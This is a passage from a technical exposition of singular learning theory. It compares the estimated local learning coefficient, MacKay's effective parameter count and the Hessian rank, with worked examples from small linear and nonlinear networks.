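Using the expansion, we could estimate λ by subtracting n L_n(w*) from the free energy of the ball and dividing by log n, but for a network the integral over the ball is too hard to compute. Lau and colleagues instead estimate λ from an average loss.

Suppose a sampler draws weights with probability proportional to exp(−nβ × excess loss), where β is the inverse temperature. Setting β = 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and smaller values spread the draws more widely. If the volume is proportional to ε^λ, the excess loss of the draws has a density proportional to ε^(λ−1) exp(−nβε). This is a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ), so multiplying the mean excess loss by nβ gives λ.

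The procedure has five steps.

1. Train the network and take the final weights as w*.
2. Set β = 1/log n. Watanabe proved that exactly one β makes the average of n L_n equal to the free energy, and that this β multiplied by log n approaches 1 as n grows.
3. Add a Gaussian pull of strength g towards w*, so that the target density is proportional to exp(−nβL_n(w) − (g/2)‖w − w*‖²). The pull stands in for the ball.
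4. Start at w* and sample with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step moves the weights by −(s/2)[nβ∇L_B(w) + g(w − w*)] and adds Gaussian noise of variance s to each weight. L_B is the average loss on a small random batch of examples, so a step costs about as much as a step of training.
5. Discard the early draws, average the loss over the rest, and compute the estimated LLC as (n/log n) × (mean loss of the draws − L_n(w*)).

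With 10,000 examples, n/log n is 1,086. If λ is 50, the average loss of the draws should be about 0.046 higher than the trained network's loss.

The high temperature reduces the effect of noise in the training data. At β = 1, the draws stay so close to the minimum that their excess loss is comparable with the random differences between L_n and L. At β = 1/log n, the excess loss is log n times larger, while the random differences grow only as the square root of log n. Watanabe's expansion of the tempered average can still include a random term of order √(λ log n/2), which leads to an error of order √(λ/(2 log n)) in the estimate. For λ = 50 and n = 10,000, this error is about 1.6. Halving it would take 10¹⁶ examples, because log n has to quadruple.

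The estimate also depends on the sampler's settings, and Lau and colleagues consider the step size s the most important. If it is too small, the sampler does not spread out fully and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, numerical errors push the estimate up or make it infinite. They recommend running the sampler until the loss stops rising, and in their experiments they kept only the last tenth of the draws. They suggest values from 1 to 10 for g. A much stronger pull overwhelms the gradient of the loss, and a very weak one lets the sampler reach points with lower loss than w*, which can make the estimate negative.

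### What is proved and what is conjectured

The expansion for the ball is a theorem under conditions on the model and the minimum. For the problem with a Gaussian pull instead of the ball, Lau and colleagues show only that the tempered average and the free energy have the same coefficient of log n. They conjecture that this coefficient equals λ at w* for suitable values of g, but they do not know exactly which values are suitable.

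A model with one parameter, y = (w + 1)(w − 1)²x, shows why g matters. If the true slope is zero, both w = −1 and w = 1 are perfect solutions, with local coefficients of 1/2 and 1/4. With w* = −1 and n = 10,000, about two thirds of the tempered distribution lies near w = 1 when g = 1, but only about one part in 10 million does when g = 10. For any fixed g, the solution at w = 1 dominates once there is enough data, because g reduces its weight by a fixed factor while the advantage of its lower λ keeps growing with n. A real sampler that starts at −1 would almost never get there, because the excess loss between the two solutions rises to 0.7. Its estimate would then be local only because it failed to explore the whole distribution, a situation the theorems don't cover.

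The sampler, SGLD, also has no theoretical guarantee of converging in this use, and its convergence is hard to check when the true λ is unknown, as Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026) point out in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*. A smaller problem is that training finds a minimum of L_n instead of L, so the procedure uses the same data twice. Lau and colleagues saw no harm from this in linear networks, where exact coefficients are available for comparison.

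The theorems assume that the examples are independent draws from one distribution, and that the parameters lie in a bounded set whose boundary is defined by analytic functions. The log-probability of the data must also be an analytic function of the parameters. Networks with rectified linear units, which output zero for every negative input, violate this last condition because their output has kinks. Lau and colleagues note that many of the technical assumptions are sufficient but not necessary.

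Another condition, relatively finite variance, is harder to judge. It requires all the best parameters to give the same distribution. Let f be an example's log probability under the best parameters minus its log probability under w. The mean of f must be at least a fixed positive multiple of the mean of f². The condition always holds if the model can reproduce the true distribution exactly. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the assumption is for networks trained on real data.

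The point w* must be a local minimum of the population loss with positive prior density, and it must have the smallest λ of all the equally good points in the ball. For the loss w₁²w₂⁴, the coefficient at (0, 0.1) is 1/2, but a ball around that point with a radius above 0.1 includes the origin, where the coefficient is 1/4. The free energy of that ball therefore has the coefficient 1/4. Muta and Imaizumi avoid the ambiguity in the definition by shrinking the ball to a point, and they prove that the limit always exists, but a sampler always covers a region of nonzero size.

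### Exact values for small models

Researchers have worked out exact coefficients for only a few families of models, mostly one family at a time. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues provide an algorithm for any polynomial loss in two parameters. It uses the Newton polygon, which is built by plotting a point at (i, j) for each term w₁^i w₂^j, extending every point upwards and to the right, and taking the convex hull. In suitable coordinates, if the diagonal enters the hull at (δ, δ), then λ = 1/δ. For w₁²w₂⁴ the diagonal enters at (4, 4), which gives λ = 1/4, and for w₁² + w₂² it enters at (1, 1), which gives λ = 1.

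This method can give the wrong λ if the coordinates are unsuitable. The polygon of (w₁ − w₂)² also gives 1, but λ is 1/2 because the loss depends on a single combination of the parameters. The algorithm finds suitable coordinates in a finite number of steps, whereas earlier methods could run forever on some polynomials. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues applied it to networks that reuse the same two weights in every layer and found that λ can fall as layers are added.

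Graziani's results cover polynomial networks with more weights, observed with Gaussian noise. Let d′ be the number of weights minus the number of independent ways to rescale them without changing the function. If the Hessian has rank d′ at every real parameter that gives the true function, then λ = d′/2 and m = 1. If the rank drops to r at one of these parameters inside the parameter region, λ is at most (d′ + r)/4. If the rank stays at d′, λ does not fall where the set of functions the network can represent crosses itself, contrary to what Graziani had expected, because each parameter lies on only one of the crossing branches. In an example with d′ = 8, he obtains λ = 4 at such a crossing.

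Suzuki and colleagues derived λ for a model of test scores in which the probability that person i answers question j correctly depends on a_j(θ_i − b_j). Here θ_i is the person's ability, b_j is the question's difficulty, and a_j is its discrimination, which measures how strongly the answer depends on ability. With 10 questions and 5 people, the model has 24 free parameters once one ability is fixed at zero. If every question discriminates and the abilities differ, 2λ is 23. If all five people have the same ability, it is 14, and if no question discriminates, it is 10. These values assume that the same people answer the full set of questions more and more times, so they do not directly apply to the usual case, in which more and more people take the test.

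*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives a formula for an upper bound on λ at parameters that reproduce the true distribution.

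## Where the two counts agree

MacKay's count N_eff(z) depends on a cut-off z, while 2λ is a single number for each minimum. They become comparable as the amount of data n grows with the prior fixed, because z = α/n goes to zero. In this limit, each direction with positive curvature counts as one and each direction with zero curvature counts as zero, so N_eff(z) rises to the Hessian rank r. The two counts then agree wherever 2λ = r. If the loss is quadratic, the estimated LLC also has an exact relation to MacKay's count for any amount of data.

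### Regular minima

In the simplest case, described in *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss* (2025), the best parameter is unique and lies in the interior of the parameter region, and all d eigenvalues of the Hessian there are positive. If the model can also reproduce the true distribution and the prior density at the best parameter is positive, then λ = d/2. Since r = d, both counts give d.

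These conditions depend on the true distribution as well as the model, so a singular model such as y = w³x can meet them. If the true slope is 8, the only best parameter is w = 2, where the curvature is 144 and both counts are 1.

At finite n, N_eff(z) is smaller than d by the sum of z/(h_i + z), so the flattest directions determine how much data it takes for the two counts to agree. For the four curved directions of the earlier five-direction model, with a prior precision of 100, N_eff rises from 3.40 at 10,000 examples to 3.99 at a million, while the exact value of 2λ stays at 4.

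### Minimally singular minima

At a minimally singular minimum, the excess loss is a sum of r squares in suitable coordinates, so 2λ = r. A smooth change of coordinates can change the Hessian's non-zero eigenvalues at a minimum, but not how many there are. N_eff(z) at a fixed z therefore depends on the coordinates, but its limit as z → 0 is r in all of them.

The product model y = abx with a true slope of 6 is an example. Its one non-zero eigenvalue is 13 at (2, 3), 37 at (1, 6) and 144.25 at (12, ½). N_eff(0.01) is 0.9992, 0.9997 and 0.9999 at these points, and 2λ is 1 at all three. If the true slope is only 0.001, the non-zero eigenvalue at the solution with a = b is 0.002. 2λ is still 1 there, but N_eff(0.01) is 0.17. With a prior precision of 100, N_eff reaches 0.99 at about 5 million examples.

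In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) compare three minima, each with two parameters. At a loss tolerance of 1/256, specifying a point takes about 8 bits for an ordinary bowl (λ = 1), 4 for a valley with one flat direction (λ = ½) and 2 for a more degenerate crossing (λ = ¼). In the limit, MacKay's count matches 2λ for the bowl and the valley.

When the parameters are matrices, minima that compute the same function can have different counts. Muta and Imaizumi analyse a linear network with 3 inputs, 2 hidden units and 10 outputs, which has 26 weights. The true function is a matrix of rank 1, so one of the hidden units can be idle. If the idle unit's input weights are all zero but some output weight is not, 2λ and r are both 14. If its output weights are all zero but some input weight is not, both are 21.

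A 10-by-3 matrix of rank 1 has 12 degrees of freedom, and the idle unit adds more. In the first case, changing any of the idle unit's 3 input weights changes the function, but one of these changes duplicates a change the working unit's weights can already produce, so the idle unit adds 2 degrees of freedom. In the second case, it adds 9 for the same reason, since it has 10 output weights.

Muta and Imaizumi also treat a linear network with three weight matrices and a true function of zero. It has 5 inputs, hidden layers of 3 and 2 units, and one output, for a total of 23 weights. Both counts are 2, 3 or 5, depending on whether the last, the middle or the first matrix is zero while the other two have ones on the diagonal. (The article prints the first λ as ½, but its own formula gives 1.)

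The two counts can also agree in nonlinear networks. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) considers networks whose hidden units square a weighted sum of the inputs. Such a network computes a quadratic polynomial, and its weights affect the loss only through the polynomial's coefficients. If the network has at least as many hidden units as inputs, and the matrix of second-order coefficients in the true function has full rank, then λ is half the number of coefficients.

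With 10 inputs, the polynomial has 55 second-order coefficients, 10 linear ones and a constant, for a total of 66. A network with 50 hidden units has 601 parameters and one with 100 has 1,201, but 2λ is 66 for both. The Hessian rank is also 66 if the inputs vary enough to distinguish between polynomials.

For an analytic loss, 2λ equals r only at minimally singular minima. This follows from a splitting lemma that Muta and Imaizumi use to prove r ≤ 2λ. Near any minimum, the excess loss can be written in suitable coordinates as a sum of r squares plus a remainder that depends only on the other coordinates and has no quadratic part. Learning coefficients of separate terms add, so λ is r/2 plus the remainder's coefficient, and 2λ equals r only if that coefficient is zero. This requires the remainder to vanish on a region of positive volume. Because the remainder is analytic, it then vanishes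 everywhere nearby, leaving only the squares and the flat directions.

### The LLC estimator on a quadratic loss

The exact relation at finite n follows from the definitions of the two quantities. Suppose the training loss is quadratic around the trained weights w*, and let u_i be the displacement from w* along the i-th eigenvector of its Hessian:

L_n(w) − L_n(w*) = ½ Σ h_i u_i².

1. The sampler draws weights with probability proportional to exp(−nβ[L_n(w) − L_n(w*)] − (g/2)‖w − w*‖²). In the coordinates u_i, the exponent is −½ Σ (nβh_i + g)u_i².
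2. This is a product of independent Gaussians. Each u_i has mean zero and variance 1/(nβh_i + g).
3. Direction i raises the loss by ½h_i u_i², which averages ½h_i/(nβh_i + g). The mean excess loss is the sum of these terms.
4. The estimator multiplies the mean excess loss by nβ, which gives ½ Σ nβh_i/(nβh_i + g).
5. Dividing the top and bottom of each fraction by nβ gives

estimated LLC = ½ Σ h_i/(h_i + g/(nβ)) = ½ N_eff(g/(nβ)).

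At the usual inverse temperature β = 1/log n, the cut-off is z = g log n/n. Twice the estimated LLC is therefore MacKay's count, with the localization strength g in place of the prior precision α and nβ in place of n. MacKay's prior is centred at zero and the sampler's at w*, but the centre does not affect the variances. According to *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025), the estimator remains valid if β is another fixed multiple of 1/log n, but doubling β halves the cut-off.

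For the five-direction model with n = 10,000 and g = 100, nβ is 1,086:

| h_i | Standard deviation of the draws | Share of N_eff at z = 0.01 | Share of N_eff at z = 0.092 | Contribution to estimated LLC | Contribution to exact λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.999 | 0.991 | 0.495 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.029 | 0.990 | 0.916 | 0.458 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.069 | 0.909 | 0.521 | 0.260 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.095 | 0.500 | 0.098 | 0.049 | 0.5 |
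| 0 | 0.100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | 3.40 | 2.53 | 1.26 | 2 |

At the sampler's higher temperature, 10,000 examples constrain the weights only as much as 1,086 would. This raises the cut-off from 0.01 to 0.092 and lowers the count from 3.40 to 2.53. The estimated LLC is half the lower count, 1.26, although the exact λ is 2. More draws would not remove this difference, because 1.26 is the average over the whole distribution.

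Weakening the pull improves the estimated LLC, which is 1.71 at g = 10 and 1.95 at g = 1. More data also improves the estimate, but slowly. With g = 100, it reaches 1.9 at about 620,000 examples, whereas MacKay's count with α = 100 reaches the corresponding value of 3.8 at about 47,000.

A fair comparison of the two counts on a trained network therefore needs the same cut-off for both. N_eff(α/n) may differ from twice the estimated LLC simply because α/n differs from g log n/n. Once the cut-offs match, any remaining difference comes from the loss not being quadratic or from errors in the sampling.

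*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) describes the estimator as a "degeneracy-aware effective parameter count". On a quadratic loss, this description is exact apart from the factor of two. Like MacKay's count, the estimator has trouble with slightly negative eigenvalues, which can make the estimate negative.

The formula also shows how the estimator differs from some older measures of flatness. Lau and colleagues compare it with a measure from PAC-Bayes theory (a family of bounds on test error), which is the average rise in loss when Gaussian noise with the same variance σ² is added to every weight. This rise is about ½σ² Σ h_i, so in the five-direction model the steepest direction accounts for 90 percent of it. The LLC sampler takes smaller steps in steeper directions, so no positive eigenvalue can contribute more than ½. When g is very large,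 this adjustment disappears because every direction has a variance close to 1/g, and the estimate becomes proportional to the sum of the eigenvalues.

Muta and Imaizumi estimated the LLC of small networks with a smooth activation function (GELU) and compared twice the estimate with the Hessian's eigenvalues, many of which were close to zero. They propose twice the estimated LLC as an upper bound on the Hessian rank, which could help decide which eigenvalues to treat as zero. Their theorem guarantees this bound for the exact LLC, but on a quadratic loss whose Hessian has no negative eigenvalues, twice the estimate cannot exceed the rank.

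With their settings of 1,024 inputs and g = 1, the cut-off is 0.0068. If the loss were quadratic, the estimate would therefore be a soft count of the eigenvalues above roughly that size. This fits their observation that the estimate roughly bounds the number of large eigenvalues.

Their sampling run was also short. On a quadratic loss, a sampler that starts at w* and takes t small steps of size s reaches a fraction 1 − exp(−st(nβh_i + g)) of the final variance in direction i. They took 2,500 steps of size 0.0003 and discarded the first 750. In a direction whose curvature equals the cut-off, the average variance over the remaining draws would be about 60 percent of its final value, which lowers the estimate further.

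### Two slopes against log n

The two formulas match because N_eff/2 and λ are both slopes against log n. MacKay's penalty for posterior contraction is ½ Σ log((n h_i + α)/α). With α and the eigenvalues held fixed, its derivative with respect to log n is

½ Σ n h_i/(n h_i + α) = ½ N_eff(α/n).

Likewise, λ is the slope of the free energy against log n for large n, after subtracting the loss of the best fit. In the five-direction model with α = 100, doubling the data from 10,000 to 20,000 examples raises the contraction penalty from 7.31 to 8.52. Dividing the increase by log 2 gives a slope of 1.75, between the values of N_eff/2 at 10,000 examples (1.70) and 20,000 examples (1.81). As n grows further, the slope approaches λ = 2.

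The estimator measures a slope of this kind for any loss, quadratic or not. Define a local free energy as

F(β) = −log ∫ exp(−nβ[L_n(w) − L_n(w*)] − (g/2)‖w − w*‖²) dw.

The estimated LLC is the derivative of F(β) with respect to log β, which equals nβ times the excess loss averaged over the sampler's distribution. Since n and β appear only as a product, the derivative with respect to log n is the same if L_n is held fixed. For a quadratic loss, F(β) equals MacKay's contraction penalty up to a constant, with nβ in place of n and g in place of α, so its derivative with respect to log β must be half his effective parameter count.

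The learning coefficient corresponds to what physicists call heat capacity, the rise in a system's average energy per unit of temperature. Lau and colleagues credit LaMont and Wiggins with this view. Here the energy is n times the excess loss, and the temperature is 1/β. In classical physics, each quadratic term in the energy adds ½ to the heat capacity, in units of Boltzmann's constant. If the pull is negligible, each curved direction likewise adds ½ to the estimated LLC.

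When the pull is noticeable, the average energy is no longer proportional to the temperature, so the estimated LLC, which is the average energy divided by the temperature, differs slightly from the derivative of the average energy with respect to temperature. *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) defines a temperature-dependent coefficient λ(β) as this derivative, which is the heat capacity in the strict sense and equals β² times the variance of the energy.

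On a quadratic loss, each direction adds ½f to the estimated LLC and ½f² to the strict heat capacity, where f = h_i/(h_i + z). In the five-direction model with g = 100, the estimated LLC is 1.26 and the strict heat capacity is 1.05. Both approach 2 as z goes to zero, but the strict heat capacity is further from 2 at any positive z. However, errors in the loss at w* don't affect it, because that loss cancels out. *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* uses the strict version in an estimator that fits a curve to the average energy at several temperatures and takes the slope at β = 1/log n.

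### A quartic direction

The estimator also counts directions that the Hessian misses, because it does not assume that the loss is quadratic. Suppose the excess loss along one direction is u⁴. Without the pull, the draws have density proportional to exp(−nβu⁴). Substituting t = (nβ)^(1/4)u shows that the integral of exp(−nβu⁴) is proportional to (nβ)^(−1/4). Its negative logarithm therefore rises as ¼ log β, so the direction contributes ¼ to the estimated LLC, which is the exact λ of u⁴. A quadratic direction would contribute ½. The same calculation for u^(2k) gives 1/(2k), which is also exact. MacKay's count gives the u⁴ direction zero at any cut-off, because the second derivative of u⁴ at zero is zero.

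The pull also reduces the quartic direction's contribution, which at n = 10,000 is 0.25 for g = 1, 0.23 for g = 10 and 0.10 for g = 100. If the quartic direction replaces the flat direction in the five-direction model, the exact λ rises from 2 to 2.25. With g = 100, the estimated LLC rises from 1.26 to 1.36, while N_eff at the same cut-off stays at 2.53.

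## Where higher-order terms make them differ

A quartic direction adds ¼ to the learning coefficient λ but nothing to the Hessian rank r, which depends only on second derivatives. Because of such directions, 2λ exceeds r at any minimum that is not minimally singular, by an amount that depends on the higher derivatives.

### Bounds on λ from the Hessian rank

If a model has d parameters and an analytic loss, every minimum of the population loss satisfies

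r/2 ≤ λ ≤ r/2 + (d − r)/4.

In terms of parameter counts, 2λ lies between r and the average of r and d.

The lower bound holds because higher-order terms are too small near the minimum to cancel a quadratic term. Muta and Imaizumi prove the splitting lemma, which makes this precise.

1. Put the minimum at the origin and rotate the axes. Let the r coordinates u point along the eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues, and the other d − r coordinates v along those with eigenvalue zero.
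2. For each small v, find the u that minimizes the loss. The implicit function theorem guarantees that this point varies smoothly with v, because the second derivatives with respect to u form an invertible matrix.
3. Measure u from this point instead of from the origin. At fixed v the loss then has no linear term in u, and Taylor's formula writes it as its lowest value plus uᵀBu. The matrix B changes with u and v but stays positive definite near the minimum.
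4. Take B^(1/2)u as the new u, which turns uᵀBu into a plain sum of squares.

In these coordinates the excess loss is ‖u‖² + R(v), where R(v) is the lowest excess loss at that v. Learning coefficients of separate terms add, so λ is r/2 plus the learning coefficient of R, and is therefore at least r/2. Muta and Imaizumi credit the idea to a sketch in the appendix of a paper by Wang and colleagues.

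The lemma also shortens some exact calculations. Watanabe's three-parameter network has an excess loss of (ab + c)² + a²b⁴, and only c has curvature at the origin, so r = 1. Minimizing over c gives c = −ab and leaves R = a²b⁴, which has a coefficient of ¼. Therefore λ = r/2 + ¼ = ¾, the value that Watanabe obtained from four separate coordinate changes. Holding c at zero instead would leave a²b² + a²b⁴, whose coefficient of ½ is too large.

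The upper bound comes from a forum post by Bushnaq (2024), *The Hessian rank bounds the learning coefficient*. He starts from the integral of exp(−n × excess loss) and stretches the curved coordinates by n^(1/2) and the others by n^(1/4). As n grows, the stretched integral stays above a positive constant. Undoing the stretch multiplies it by n to the power −r/2 − (d − r)/4, so the original integral cannot shrink faster than that. By Watanabe's theorem, the original integral shrinks as n^(−λ), apart from a logarithmic factor, so λ is at most r/2 + (d − r)/4.

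The factor n^(1/4) works because the loss has no cubic term in v alone. Such a term would change sign at the minimum, so the loss would fall below its lowest value on one side. Bushnaq's first version had a 3 in the denominator instead of a 4, until Dmitry Vaintrob spotted the improvement.

Bushnaq presents the bound as his own claim, says he could not find it in the literature, and asks readers to report problems with the proof. For an analytic loss, the splitting lemma provides an independent check. R has no quadratic part, and it has no cubic part because it is never negative. Near the origin, R is therefore at most a constant times ‖v‖⁴, which has learning coefficient (d − r)/4 in d − r dimensions. Graziani's bound for polynomial networks, (d′ + r)/4, has the same form as Bushnaq's, except that d′ does not count the independent ways to rescale the weights.

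The product model y = abx has λ = ½ whether the true slope is 6 or 0. This value equals the lower bound when the slope is 6, where the rank is 1, and the upper bound at the origin when the slope is 0, where the rank is 0.

If only one eigenvalue is zero, R depends on a single coordinate v. R is either zero everywhere or proportional to v^(2k) near the minimum for some k ≥ 2, so 2λ is either d − 1 or d − 1 + 1/k. *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models* (Kurumadani, 2024) derives λ for this case directly from the Taylor expansion of the log-likelihood ratio, when only one parameter gives the true distribution.

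MacKay's count fits below both quantities. Each positive eigenvalue contributes less than one to N_eff(z), so at a minimum of the population loss

N_eff(z) ≤ r ≤ 2λ.

The inequality r ≤ 2λ need not hold for the estimated LLC, or at trained weights where some eigenvalues are negative. Muta and Imaizumi also use it to bound test error near a perfect solution.

### The Hessian rank of linear networks

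*Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps* (Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann, 2021) gives formulas for the rank of the Hessian in deep linear networks. It splits the Hessian of the squared loss into two parts. The outer-product part depends on the first derivatives of the predictions with respect to the weights. The functional part multiplies the second derivatives of the predictions by the prediction errors, so it vanishes when the network matches the true function.

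Suppose the network has n_in inputs, n_out outputs and a narrowest layer of width q, counting the input and output layers. If no input is a linear combination of the others and every weight matrix has the highest rank its shape allows, the outer-product part has rank

q(n_in + n_out − q).

This is the number of degrees of freedom of an n_out-by-n_in matrix of rank q. The hidden layers affect it only if one of them is the narrowest layer.

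The full Hessian has a higher rank before training. With D weight matrices and M hidden units in total, the rank is 2qM − Dq² + q(n_in + n_out). Singh and colleagues proved a slightly larger upper bound and observed exactly this rank in experiments on small image data sets, computing every eigenvalue in double precision.

For example, a network with 64 inputs, hidden layers of 50, 20, 20 and 20 units, and 10 outputs has 5,200 weights. The formulas give a rank of 2,440 at a random starting point and 640 at a perfect fit. The difference of 1,800 comes entirely from the prediction errors.

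If the true matrix has rank q, the highest the network can represent, then 2λ is also 640. The outer-product part has the same rank at all nearby weights, so the minimum is minimally singular.

*Depth, Not Data* (2026) studies the sizes of the eigenvalues as well as their number. Under its assumptions about the data and weights, the outer-product part has only two distinct non-zero eigenvalues, and the larger is exactly D times the smaller. Depth therefore changes the curvature without changing the narrowest layer, on which the rank depends.

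Singh and colleagues also tested networks with tanh and rectified linear units. The Hessians of these networks have many tiny eigenvalues that are not exactly zero, but the formulas for linear networks still predicted how many eigenvalues were substantial. In one network with rectified linear units, keeping only that many eigenvectors reproduced the Hessian with an error of 0.002 percent.

When the true matrix has a lower rank than the network allows, a perfect solution can contain weight matrices that have lost rank. For two matrices W₁ and W₂, the Hessian rank at such a solution is

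n_in · rank(W₂) + n_out · rank(W₁) − rank(W₁) · rank(W₂).

These are the solutions where the Hessian rank and 2λ can differ.

### An idle unit with all its weights at zero

Muta and Imaizumi's linear network with 3 inputs, 2 hidden units and 10 outputs has such a solution. The two counts agree at the two minima described earlier, where the idle unit has either zero input weights or zero output weights. At a third minimum, all 13 of the idle unit's weights are zero. Both weight matrices then have rank 1, so r is 3 + 10 − 1 = 12 and r/2 is 6. But λ is 7, the same as at the first minimum, where only the input weights are zero.

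The 26 parameters at the third minimum fall into three groups. The network's matrix is abᵀ + stᵀ, where a and b are the output and input weights of the working unit, and s and t are those of the idle unit. We choose the axes so that the true matrix has a 1 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere.

Small changes to a and b alter the first row and first column of the matrix, which have 10 + 3 − 1 = 12 entries. These give the 12 curved directions.

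The idle unit adds the product stᵀ, which is second-order small because s and t both start at zero. The working unit can cancel its effect in the first row and column, but not in the remaining 9-by-2 block. In suitable coordinates, the excess loss from this block is ‖s′‖²‖t′‖² up to constant factors, where s′ has 9 components and t′ has 2.

The last three directions are exactly flat. One scales a up and b down, and the other two change the first components of s and t while the working unit compensates.

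| Directions | Number | Excess loss | Added to r | Added to 2λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working unit's effect on the first row and column | 12 | Sum of squares | 12 | 12 |
| Idle unit's effect on the 9-by-2 block | 11 | ‖s′‖²‖t′‖² | 0 | 2 |
| Changes that cancel | 3 | Zero | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 26 | | 12 | 14 |

The coefficient of a product is the smaller of its factors' coefficients. Here ‖s′‖² has coefficient 9/2 and ‖t′‖² has coefficient 1, so the 11 directions together add 1 to λ. They would add 2.75 if each were a separate quartic direction.

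The easiest way to keep the product small is to hold the two components of t′ near zero and let the other nine vary. Most of the low-loss volume around the third minimum therefore lies near points where the idle unit has zero input weights and non-zero output weights, as it does at the first minimum. This is why the two minima have the same λ.

The gap can be much larger. Suppose a linear network has 10 inputs, 10 hidden units and 10 outputs, the true function is zero, and all 200 weights are zero. Every second derivative vanishes, so r is 0. The exact formula of Aoyagi and Watanabe, reproduced in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, gives 2λ = 75.

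### Reversed rankings

The Hessian rank can also put two minima in the wrong order of complexity. With three parameters, the loss w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴ has rank 0 and λ = ¾, while the loss w₁² has rank 1 and λ = ½. The first is simpler by rank, but at n = 10,000 its complexity term λ log n is 6.9, compared with 4.6 for the second.

The bounds imply that a minimum with rank r_A can have a larger learning coefficient than one with a higher rank r_B only if r_B is less than (d + r_A)/2. For example, with two parameters and ranks of 0 and 1, the learning coefficients can be equal, but the lower-rank minimum can't have the larger one.

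The order also reverses in a small neural network that Muta and Imaizumi use for numerical checks. It has 3 inputs, one output and a hidden layer of 5 units with the smooth activation function GELU. The true function is zero. They construct five minima by switching off each hidden unit, setting either its input weights or its output weight to zero. All the other weights are random.

If the network has no biases, both counts can be worked out by hand.

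- A unit with a zero output weight adds one curved direction, because changing that weight adds a new function to the output. Its three input weights have no effect and are flat.
- A unit with zero input weights adds, to first order, a linear function of the inputs. Only three independent linear functions exist, so all such units together add three curved directions, however many there are.
- If k units have zero input weights, then 3k − 3 combinations of those weights cancel to first order. Near zero, GELU is z/2 + 0.4z² plus smaller terms, so these combinations still add a quadratic function of the inputs. Its size is proportional to the square of the change in the weights, which makes the excess loss quartic. Each combination adds ¼ to λ.

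| Units with zero input weights | Units with a zero output weight | r | 2λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 8.5 |

For the last two rows, the units with zero input weights must all have output weights of the same sign. Otherwise the quadratic functions can cancel as well, and λ may be lower. The third row only requires that the two output weights do not add up to zero.

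All five minima compute the same function. From the second row to the last, the rank falls from 7 to 4 while 2λ rises from 7 to 8.5. The last of these four solutions is the simplest by Hessian rank, but it has the highest λ.

Muta and Imaizumi did not calculate these values. The sampling estimates described earlier, which roughly bounded the number of large eigenvalues, covered this network as well as one with 10 hidden units and one with five hidden layers of 3 to 7 units. These estimates only weakly confirm r ≤ 2λ, because the runs were short and many eigenvalues were close to zero.

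When Muta and Imaizumi repeated the experiment with rectified linear units, the results did not clearly support the inequality. They point out that this activation function has a kink, so the loss is not analytic and the theorem does not apply.

Suppose a model has one weight w, its inputs x are positive, and the true function is zero. The model outputs wx if w is positive and 0 otherwise, so the loss is flat to the left of w = 0 and quadratic to the right. Half of any small interval centered on zero has no excess loss, so the volume of low-loss weights does not shrink to zero as the loss threshold does, and λ is 0. The second derivative at w = 0 is zero from the left and positive from the right, so the Hessian rank is not well defined there.

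The experiment does not establish that kinks caused the unclear result. The short sampling runs could have lowered the estimates for these networks too.

### Bounds that use the network's structure

Bushnaq's upper bound depends only on r and d, but Kurumadani's bounds also use the form of the model. In *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (2024), he calculates λ at points where the set of perfect parameters is smooth. Each of these values is an upper bound on the learning coefficient of the whole model, because that coefficient is the smallest local one. However, the smallest local value may occur where the set crosses itself, and for some three-layer networks this method gives a bound far above the known coefficient.

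Kurumadani's later paper, *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, covers points where the redundant hidden units have all their weights at zero. The bound, which he explains as a shopping problem, requires an analytic activation function that is zero at zero.

1. The budget is the number of input weights of the redundant units.
2. The shopper wants as many items as these units have output weights.
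3. An item is a monomial in the inputs, such as x₁² or x₁x₂, that the redundant units can add to one of the outputs. Its price is its degree. The shop stocks only the degrees that appear in the Taylor series of the activation function.
4. The shopper buys the cheapest items first and may buy a fraction of an item.

The bound on 2λ is the Hessian rank plus the number of monomials selected. A monomial of higher degree counts more against the selection limit because its coefficient contains higher powers of the input weights, which are close to zero.

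Take a tanh network with one input, one output, 5 hidden units and a true function of zero. At the point where all 10 weights are zero, r is 0. The Taylor series of tanh contains only the odd powers 1, 3, 5 and so on. The upper bound on 2λ is the number of these powers, taken in order and counting a fraction of the last, that fit within a total of 5. The first two add up to 4, and the remaining 1 is a fifth of the third, so 2λ is at most 2.2. Bushnaq's bound for this point is 5.

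The value 2.2 is exact, because the formula agrees with Aoyagi's 2009 result for tanh networks with one input. With 50 hidden units, the first seven odd numbers account for 49, and the remaining 1 is a fifteenth of the next odd number, so 2λ is only 7 + 1/15, or about 7.07. Since the first k odd numbers add up to k², 2λ grows roughly as the square root of the number of hidden units, while the Hessian rank at this point stays at zero.

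With more than one input, the bound can be too high. For the linear network with 200 weights it gives 100, as Bushnaq's does, but the exact value of 2λ is 75.

### Can the eigenvalues predict λ?

Bushnaq concludes from his bounds that the Hessian's eigenvalues can give "a pretty good idea" of λ, especially when few of them are zero. In *Quantifying Degeneracy in Singular Models via the Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Murfet and Wei (2023) conclude the opposite, that Hessian-based measures "cannot account for the true nature of degeneracy".

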